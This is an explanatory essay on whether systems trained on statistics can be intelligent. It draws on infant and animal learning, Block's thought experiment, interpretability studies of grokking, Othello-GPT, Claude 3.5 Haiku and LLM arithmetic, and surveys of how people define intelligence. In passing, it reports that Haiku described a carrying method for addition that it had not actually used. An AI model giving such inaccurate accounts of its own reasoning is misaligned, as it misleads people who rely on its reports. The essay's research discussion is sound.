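Human babies also learn from statistics. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* describes a famous experiment in which eight-month-olds listened to a monotone stream of syllables for two minutes. The stream consisted of four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, so "da" followed "bi" with probability 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of 1/3. Afterwards,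 the babies listened differently to the words than to sequences that crossed a word boundary, such as "kupado".

The babies might just have noticed that "bidaku" was more common, because "kupado" occurs only when "padoti" follows "bidaku", which is a third of the time. *Structured Sequence Learning* reports that in a later experiment the two kinds of sequence were equally common, and babies could still tell them apart by the probabilities. Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) found in *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* that the brain activity of sleeping newborns began to follow the rhythm of the hidden words within two minutes.

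Marc Hauser, Elissa Newport and Richard Aslin reported in 2001 that cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, could also pick out the words after about 20 minutes of listening. In 2005, Juan Toro and Josep Trobalón found that rats could do it too, but only by tracking how often syllables occurred together. When that clue was missing, the rats did not use the probabilities as babies do.

Babies and tamarins can both track syllables, but only babies grow up to talk, so tracking syllables is not enough for language. Still, a baby who couldn't find any words in a stream of speech would have trouble learning a language. People seem to use other methods as well. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* contrasts the automatic learning of transitions, which babies and monkeys share, with a human "language of thought" that may store a sequence as a short description, such as "AB four times"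 for ABABABAB.

### The associative learning paradox

People admire associative learning in programs that beat champions at chess and Go but discount it in animals. Lind (2018) described this paradox in *What can associative learning do for planning?* before Wasserman's laboratory did.

The two kinds of learning do have error correction in common. In 1960, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published an error-correction rule for training simple networks. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner arrived at essentially the same rule to explain how animals learn, and Turner and Wasserman's pigeon model uses it. Backpropagation extends error correction to networks with many layers.

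This extension makes a large difference because training a deep network also changes its hidden layers, so the network can develop features it did not start with. In the pigeon model, learning changes only the links from the hidden layer to the response. Soto and Wasserman suspect that real pigeons are similar, learning which of their existing visual features to rely on without changing the features themselves. *Social learning through associative processes* notes that the champion game programs also combined association with sophisticated perception and other components, such as AlphaGo's search. It is therefore consistent to admire the programs more than the pigeon.

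People who accept the paradox can resolve it by denying that machines are intelligent or by giving animals more credit. Wasserman takes the first approach, saying of a program that beats people at chess, "Is it smart? No". Lind and his colleagues prefer the second. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) proposes a model that can learn the best possible behaviour in many natural situations by chaining simple steps together.

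Lind used this model to simulate two well-known studies of planning. In one, orangutans and bonobos learned to get a reward with a tool. Later, while the reward was out of reach, they chose between that tool and three useless objects, then left the room and returned after 1 or 14 hours. In the other, ravens made similar choices up to 17 hours ahead. The experimenters concluded that the animals were planning for the future.

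Lind's simulated animals also learned to choose the right tool, although they had no way to imagine the future. The model stores a value for each action and another for each object. When an object regularly leads to food, it becomes rewarding in itself, much as a rabbit comes to like a trainer's click that comes before food. The simulated animal takes the tool because it values the tool, and when it returns to the apparatus it repeats what worked before. Lind concludes only that associative learning could explain the results. His simulations do not show that apes and ravens lack foresight, since an animal with foresight may still act out of habit, as people do.

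### How much do animals differ?

The British psychologist Euan Macphail argued in his 1982 book *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* that nobody had shown any difference in intellect among fish, reptiles, birds and non-human mammals. He made an exception for humans because of language. If a goldfish fails a task that a monkey passes, the goldfish may have seen the display poorly, cared less about the food or found the response awkward. To show that the goldfish is less intelligent, a psychologist would have to rule out all such explanations.

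The striped discs seem to be a counterexample. A pigeon that could not see the stripes or did not want the food would do badly on both tasks, so neither problem can explain why macaques find rules easier than diagonals and pigeons do not. But Macphail could reply that the difference is one of perception, because pigeons may see width and tilt as a single quality. Smith and colleagues note that people lose their advantage with rules when they cannot easily separate two features, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

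Pusch and colleagues report that crows learn abstract rules much faster than pigeons do, which is another difficulty for Macphail. It seems unlikely that eyesight or appetite explains every such difference, though his challenge is a useful reminder that a single failure proves little.

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the important difference between humans and all other animals is that only humans reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy. They accepted that animals recognise relations they can perceive, such as two things looking alike. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. BB is correct because its shapes match each other, which is the same relation as in AA. The bees' novelty signal would not help here because B, C and D are all new.

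In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues, including Wasserman, reported that two hooded crows passed this kind of test after learning to match identical items, without special training on the test itself. Penn and his co-authors had already described a way to pass the pairs test without analogy. An animal shown AA could pick BB over CD by matching how varied the pictures look, since AA and BB both look uniform and CD looks varied. It is harder to explain the results of Sarah, a chimpanzee who had earlier completed analogies such as "lock is to key as tin is to tin opener", but she had spent years learning to use plastic tokens as words. Cope and colleagues suggest that language training may explain why some primates do so well at matching relations.

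So far, no animal has used relations as freely as an ordinary child does. This supports what Penn and his co-authors say about the size of the gap, but not necessarily their explanation for it. A child also hears millions of words about how things are related, and testing animals that haven't had such lessons can't tell us what they would have learned from them.

### Does the argument from animals work?

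Sceptics are right that a trait pigeons and people share equally cannot explain why people can do so much more. But pigeons and people also both have memories, and nobody concludes from this that memory has no part in intelligence.

A trait that two animals share can still explain a difference between them if one has more of it. Sparrows and albatrosses both have wings, and the albatross can glide for hours partly because its wings are so long. A pigeon's brain weighs about 2.5 grams and a human's about 1,300, so people might be able to do much more with the same basic ability to recognise patterns. The difference in weight can't prove this, because the two brains also differ in structure.

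The amount of experience can also affect what an animal learns. Pusch and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. Birds that practised on 152 pairs a day, drawn from 232 pictures, could apply the relation to new pictures, while birds that practised on a much smaller set could not. More varied examples were enough for the same kind of learner to move from particular cases to a general relation. This shows that we can't judge a way of learning by what it achieves with little data, though it doesn't show that pigeons could learn everything with enough examples.

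The argument also treats low intelligence as if it were none. If intelligence means achieving many kinds of goal in many environments, a pigeon that finds food in a strange city and flies home from hundreds of kilometres away has some. A machine only as intelligent as a pigeon would still be slightly intelligent. Some researchers avoid the word "intelligence" for such abilities. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that one factor could summarise how well pheasants did on four learning problems. It proposes calling this factor "a", for associative, to distinguish it from "g", the general intelligence that psychologists measure in people.

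The animal experiments therefore refute the claim that even a small amount of pattern recognition is enough for human-like intelligence. They leave open whether a great deal of it would be enough, and they provide little evidence about a machine that learns new features from far more data than any pigeon sees.

### Clever Hans

The opposite mistake is to see an impressive performance and assume the performer did it as a person would. In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof and was often right even when von Osten was away. A committee of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none.

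The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people hold up number cards without looking at them. Hans tapped the correct number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner did not. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop at that movement.

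The test worked because it removed the clue and left the arithmetic unchanged. New images served the same purpose in the breast-cancer experiments, because the pigeons could not have memorised them. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he had found a reliable signal that people gave without knowing it and that the experts on the committee had missed. Pfungst later learned to read the signal himself, and could tap out numbers that visitors to his laboratory were only thinking of.

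## Do systems trained on statistics learn only statistics?

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by finding questions on which the horse's method and real arithmetic gave different answers. The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that no question could distinguish from an intelligent person, and argued that it would still have no intelligence.

His example bears on a common argument about AI, which says that a network trained by fitting it to data can only match patterns. This doesn't follow, because the way developers train a system does not settle what the trained system does. A 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the argument its best-known slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without any grasp of meaning.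 That description may be right about some systems.

### A machine with every answer stored

Block's machine holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second person always replies sensibly. To make the replies sound like one person's, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the questioner's second sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and types the fourth line of one of them.

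Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play doesn't show that he is intelligent, and in the same way the machine's jokes show only its programmers' wit. But if engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, Block would count its intelligence as its own.

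Ned Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the linguistic behaviour of Block's imagined machine, rather than its inner process, shows that the machine lacks intelligence.

The machine would also have to be impossibly large. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair reply, but it makes the machine a poor guide to anything we could build. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*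 (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge compares a machine's typed answers with a person's.

Real language models are tiny by comparison. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 70 billion adjustable numbers. A list of just Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, with no conversations, would have about 14,000 entries for each of those numbers. A model that handles new conversations must therefore use the same parts for many different cases.

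Those parts need not be general rules. The serious alternative is that networks learn an enormous number of tricks. Block mentions that a machine could imitate people fairly well with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked "father" above "everybody", so it might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else the user associated with their father.

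### Adding on a clock

Researchers have found at least one clear case of a network learning a rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on simple mathematical tasks. Some networks went from guessing to perfect answers on new problems long after they had memorised the training examples. The researchers called this "grokking" but did not know what had changed inside the networks.

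Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Its clock had 113 hours, which gave 12,769 (113 × 113) possible addition problems, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

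*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method it learned as turning numbers into rotations and combining the rotations. The method is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock:

1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. Nine o'clock is 270° clockwise from the top and five o'clock is 150°. The network represents a position by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for nine and (−0.87, 0.5) for five.
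2. Combine the positions with two formulas from school trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is 60° from the top, or two o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

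On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are so close together that the correct answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. A small error could easily reverse their order. The network avoided this by using five circles at once. On the first, counting from 0 to 113 goes round 14 times, and on the others it goes round 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five circles counted equally, the scores would be:

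| Times round the circle | Correct answer | Answer 1 too high | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A wrong answer can score well on one circle but scores badly on others, and only the correct answer gets full marks on all five.

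Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five circles greatly increased the network's errors. Removing everything except the circles reduced its error score by 70%, so the other parts had only made its answers worse.

They could also see when the rule appeared. The network memorised answers for roughly the first 1,400 passes through the examples, then gradually built the circles over the next 8,000. It became good at new sums only in the final stage, when it lost the memorised answers. The training included a penalty on large connection strengths, and without this or a similar restraint the network never made the change. The penalty was an inductive bias towards the circles, which fit the examples with smaller connection strengths than the memorised answers did. The circles are also a much shorter description. Five circles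 need 1,130 coordinates, ten for each of the 113 numbers, while a full table needs 12,769 answers.

So fitting data produced a procedure that nobody had programmed, and it worked on thousands of sums the network had never seen. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in an image-generating network too. But these networks are small and have a single task, and a person who understands clocks could switch to a 114-hour clock without thousands of new examples.

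### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies the board game Othello, which is less tidy than clock arithmetic but tidier than language. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", represented as arbitrary symbols, with no rules and no indication that there was a board.

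In new games, Othello-GPT predicted an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the colour of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. But a probe can detect information that a network never uses, which was also a problem in the studies of orbit prediction. So the researchers changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then checked which moves the model predicted to be legal.

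*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model that predicts Othello moves to a creature that calls out legal moves during someone's game. If we found that the creature had laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matched the board, we would suspect that it was using them to keep track of the game. We could check by swapping a seed and listening to its next call. In 1,000 similar tests, which altered the model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

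*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the board in seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Some philosophers count such representations as a form of understanding, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the original Othello network with a hidden model of the board and the rules.

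*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that an Othello network predicts legal moves by combining many heuristics, or rules of thumb. A network can therefore have a good internal representation of the board but build it from many such rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports evidence of a more systematic process in the program Leela Chess Zero. The program represents future moves internally, and in some positions its choice depends on them.

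### Rhymes and sums in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to trace how the model reached an answer, and tested the explanation by changing activity in the original.

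In one test, Haiku had to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the researchers found internal activity that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced this activity with that for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Haiku had apparently gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although there was also a more direct route.

Rhyming couplets are a better test of whether a model that predicts one word at a time can plan ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the language model Haiku wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before it began the second line, and suppressing the activity for "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point. Haiku ended the line with the inserted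 word in 70% of cases, usually after a sentence that made some sense. The researchers found signs of such planning in only about half the poems they studied.

Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with memorised sums. One set of pathways estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums, as most people do, to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

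Haiku used the same part of the table to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. Replacing the activity for "6 + 9" with activity for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998, so this part of the table is not limited to sums written with a plus sign. Haiku also found the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese using much of the same internal activity for all three, so it had learned more than which words occur together in each language.

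These results show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how often it uses them. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published successful cases. A model could plan its rhymes and still use crude shortcuts for many other tasks.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues found many shortcuts when they studied arithmetic in four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, accounted for most of its success at each arithmetic operation. The researchers classified 91% of these units as rules of thumb. For example, one unit became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range.

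Suppose a model is solving 226 − 68, and one unit narrows the answer to about thirty candidates. If a second unit favours answers ending in 8, the leading candidates are 158, 168 and 178. A third unit that favours answers below 165 would be enough to select 158, the correct answer. None of the three units does subtraction, and if one responds too weakly, the model may choose the wrong answer.

When the researchers switched off all the units for one rule of thumb, the model's accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. This is what we would expect if the model relied on a collection of separate rules. In Pythia, these rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers saw no sign of a general method replacing them, as one had replaced memorisation in the clock network. They concluded that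 the models used neither a robust algorithm nor pure memory.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B, but reached a different conclusion. In their account, the models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase represents a number's size, and position around it represents features that repeat, such as its last digit. The models then add by rotation, much as the clock network does. When they replaced GPT-J's internal activity for a number with the position on their helix, they recovered most of the original effect on its answer, 7.2 of 8.3 points on their scale.

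But a faultless version of the rotation method would get every sum right, and on sums with numbers under 100, GPT-J got only 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The two explanations may also overlap, because a unit that responds to even answers and another that responds to answers near 160 could be using different parts of a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating features are part of the explanation, but not all of it.

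Both studies used models that treat a number such as 226 as one symbol. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school method depends on separating digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method. The results are good evidence of how these models did arithmetic in a single step, but weaker evidence of what training on text must produce.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

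A model might also learn to describe a rule without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it recognised that its own words did not rhyme. The researchers named such failures after Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

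"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, a model could pass the exam without understanding the subject.

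The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about recognising examples wrong. The reported failure rate for these questions is 0.55, on a scale where 1 matches random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

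In a further test, models produced an example of a concept and then, separately, judged it. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example 32% of the time, compared with only about 1.5% for o3-mini, a newer model trained to reason at length. But o3-mini had no such advantage in another test, in which models wrote their own questions, answered them and marked the answers. One Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked its answer wrong.

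Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. This is reasonable for rhyme schemes, and GPT-4o's failure there is hard to excuse. The assumption is less obvious for psychological biases, where models had to judge posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Many students can define a bias but miss it in a messy story. The researchers judged that the models' mistakes differed from those of people who understood the concepts, but reported no comparison with people doing the same tasks.

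A model can also do a task correctly but explain it wrongly, as Haiku did when it added correctly but described a method it had not used. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that it does or doesn't follow a rule. The failure rates apply to models from 2024 and early 2025, and don't measure how often current models fail.

### Rewards and written reasoning

GPT-4o and Haiku usually answered straight away. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. If an unusual method appears in only 3 of 100 attempts but always works, enough training could make it the model's usual method, even if people rarely write about it.

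Written reasoning also helps a network do calculations that are too long for one step, because each step can use what the network has already written. A network that cannot add two fifty-digit numbers in one step may be able to add them one digit at a time, writing down each carry.

"Statistical induction from text" therefore describes only part of how such a model is trained. Reinforcement learning is still induction in the broad sense, because it uses the results of past attempts to guide new ones. But the model makes those attempts itself, and the checks on them can reward a correct answer that no human text contains.

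*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested how much this extra training helped. It used puzzles that get harder as discs, blocks or people are added, and compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

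This looks like evidence against a learned rule, because a rule for moving three discs should also work for ten. But longer puzzles give a model more chances to make a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose someone knows the rule perfectly but has a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly.

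| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost zero |

A system's score could therefore fall to zero either because it knows the rule but applies it slightly unreliably or because it does not know the rule. The final score alone is not enough to tell which.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects that some answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a long solution may repeat an easy step while a short one may require a clever idea. The comment, whose author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, recommends accepting answers in other forms, such as a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

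These objections weaken the claim that the models had reached a basic limit of reasoning. But they don't show that the models had learned the general method, and carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is valuable in itself. The results also come from models available in early 2025. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so current models may not fail at the same problem sizes.

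### How to tell a rule from many patterns

A dense enough set of patterns can produce the same answers as a rule on every familiar case. To tell the two apart, we need cases where their answers differ.

| Test | With a rule | With many separate patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Give it cases unlike those it learned from | Accuracy stays high, apart from slips | Accuracy falls where no pattern fits well |
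| Change the rule | A few corrections improve all the answers | Each group of cases needs new learning |
| Alter an intermediate result inside the system | Everything that depends on it changes to match | Only some of the answers change |

Turner and Wasserman's pigeons failed the second test because, when the border between striped discs moved, they had to relearn the new border one region at a time. Haiku did well on the third test because changing Texas to California made it give the right capital. The arithmetic models did worse on that test because switching off one rule of thumb damaged some sums much more than others.

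A system can memorise answers on one task and learn a general rule on another, or do both within a single task. Schoolchildren memorise that 6 + 9 is 15 and learn a general rule for carrying. If we call Haiku's addition pattern matching because it contains a memorised table, we should say the same of part of theirs. It is more useful to ask how many cases each learned part covers, and whether the parts still work together on unfamiliar cases. The answer can change during training. The clock network first memorised about 3,800 sums and then, with no new examples, learned a rule that works for all 12,769.

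## What do the public and researchers mean by intelligence?

Researchers can examine a network to find out whether it has learned a general rule or a collection of shortcuts. Whether either counts as intelligence also depends on what people mean by the word. Psychologists have mostly studied what people mean by asking them, first about one another and later about animals and machines.

### Students, shoppers and train passengers

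*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes a study that the psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues published in a journal in 1981. They first asked people in a college library, at the entrance to a supermarket and in a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. They then asked experts on intelligence and another group of laypeople to rate how typical each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person, and how important it was in defining intelligence.

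The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of behaviours whose ratings rise and fall together. They found three groups in the laypeople's ratings. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) gives examples of each. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are.

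The experts' ratings produced similar groups, and Sternberg was surprised by how closely the experts and laypeople agreed. The main differences were that experts gave more weight to motivation, such as dedication to one's chosen work, and laypeople gave more weight to social skills. Laypeople who described themselves as closer to the ideal intelligent person also tended to get higher IQ scores, even though the ideal included traits that IQ tests don't measure, such as admitting mistakes.

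Sternberg thinks these results support the psychologist Ulric Neisser's suggestion that people have a prototype of an intelligent person, and call others intelligent if they resemble it closely enough. Similarly, someone might decide whether a beanbag is a chair by comparing it with a typical chair, without having a definition of "chair". The prototype of intelligence is human, because the people who listed the behaviours were thinking about other people. A language model can match part of it by writing clearly, but a pigeon matches hardly any of it, however well it learns.

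In the 1985 study, Sternberg asked laypeople and professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to rate behaviours for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. Every group except the philosophers saw intelligence and wisdom as the most closely related pair of the three. So a machine that produced an original proof might strike many people as creative without seeming much more intelligent.

Sternberg reports a reliability of 0.93 for the 30 laypeople's ratings of intelligence, so another 30 people would probably give almost the same averages. But with 30 raters, that reliability requires a correlation of only about 0.3 between any two people's ratings, where 1 would mean that they followed exactly the same pattern. Two people chosen at random could therefore have quite different ideas of intelligence, even though the group as a whole has a clear one.

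### Taiwan, Zambia and San José

*Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) compares the American results with studies from other countries. In Taiwan, Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg found five factors instead of three. One was general cognitive ability, much like what IQ tests measure. The others were understanding other people, understanding oneself, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. The last two roughly mean knowing when to show how clever one is and when to hide it.

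Robert Serpell found that Chewa adults in Zambia considered social responsibility, cooperation and obedience important to intelligence, and expected intelligent children to respect adults. A clever but disobedient child would fit the Chewa idea of intelligence less well than the American one.

Culture may not explain all of these differences. Another study of Chinese ideas of intelligence found only three factors (verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory), so the results also depend on whom researchers ask and how. Translation is also a problem. Sternberg and Kaufman mention that *ngware*, a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. An American and a Zimbabwean who disagree about whether a reckless inventor is intelligent may be talking about different qualities.

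Ideas of intelligence can also differ within a single city. In San José, California, Latino parents tended to emphasise social skills when describing an intelligent child, while Asian and Anglo parents emphasised cognitive skills, as teachers did. The closer a group's parents were to the teachers' view, the better its children performed. Sternberg and Kaufman conclude that teachers rewarded children who had grown up with the teachers' own idea of intelligence. Parents who shared that idea may also have given their children more practice in the skills that schools test. In either case, the choice of what to count as intelligence can affect people's lives.

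### What makes a dog smart?

People use different standards for dogs. Ross, Malle and Buchsbaum (2024), in *What makes Lassie smart?*, asked people to describe smart and dumb dogs in their own words. They turned the answers into 50 questions and asked 103 other people to think of either a smart dog or a dumb one and rate it on each question.

In the open answers, people often described smart dogs as good at understanding others, for example by comforting a sad owner, but hardly anyone described dumb dogs as bad at this. More often, they said a dumb dog didn't learn or didn't notice danger. In the ratings, people rated dumb dogs as clumsy, likely to repeat mistakes and slow to find treats. The questions fell into three groups, which the researchers called physical reasoning, social ability and temperament.

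Ross and colleagues point out that temperament is not really a cognitive ability. But the people in Sternberg's study counted accepting others for what they are as part of human intelligence, so their standard was not purely cognitive either. People may judge a dog partly by how well it does what they want. A wolf that ignored people and caught its own food might do badly by this standard.

*The perceptions of dog intelligence and cognitive skills* reports the views of 565 dog owners. A quarter agreed that dogs were smarter than most people, while almost half thought dogs had the mental ability of a child aged three to five. These may be different owners, and some may have been joking when they rated dogs above people. But an owner could sensibly hold both opinions by thinking of loyalty and social tact when comparing dogs with people, and of problem-solving when comparing them with children.

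Questions about thoughts and feelings produce yet another pattern. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults from 33 communities, in countries including Ecuador, Syria, Japan and Zambia. Interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether they are like human ones.

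The researchers estimated these probabilities for a child of average age in the study, nearly eleven:

| | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| If so, they are like human ones | 9% | 65% |
| If so, they are different from human ones | 78% | 17% |

The remaining answers to the second question were that animals' thoughts or feelings were partly like ours. Children were more likely to say that animals have feelings than that they have thoughts, and this difference was much larger when they compared animals with humans. Adults nearly always said that animals have both, with no clear difference between the two.

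Faunalytics' *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds*, a summary of the study, points out that the interviewers asked about "animals" in general, so one person may have been thinking of a dog and another of a fish. Having thoughts is also not the same as being intelligent. Still, the answers suggest how two people could agree about what animals do but disagree about whether they are intelligent, if one takes "intelligent" to mean "able to think" and the other takes it to mean "able to think as we do."

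### A survey of 303 researchers

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from fields including language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. They listed ten criteria, drawn mainly from published definitions, and asked which were relevant to intelligence and which current language models lacked.

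| Criterion | Meaning in the survey | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Drawing logical inferences | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar area | 74% | 32% |
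| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing set objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction | Being part of a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | Being in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

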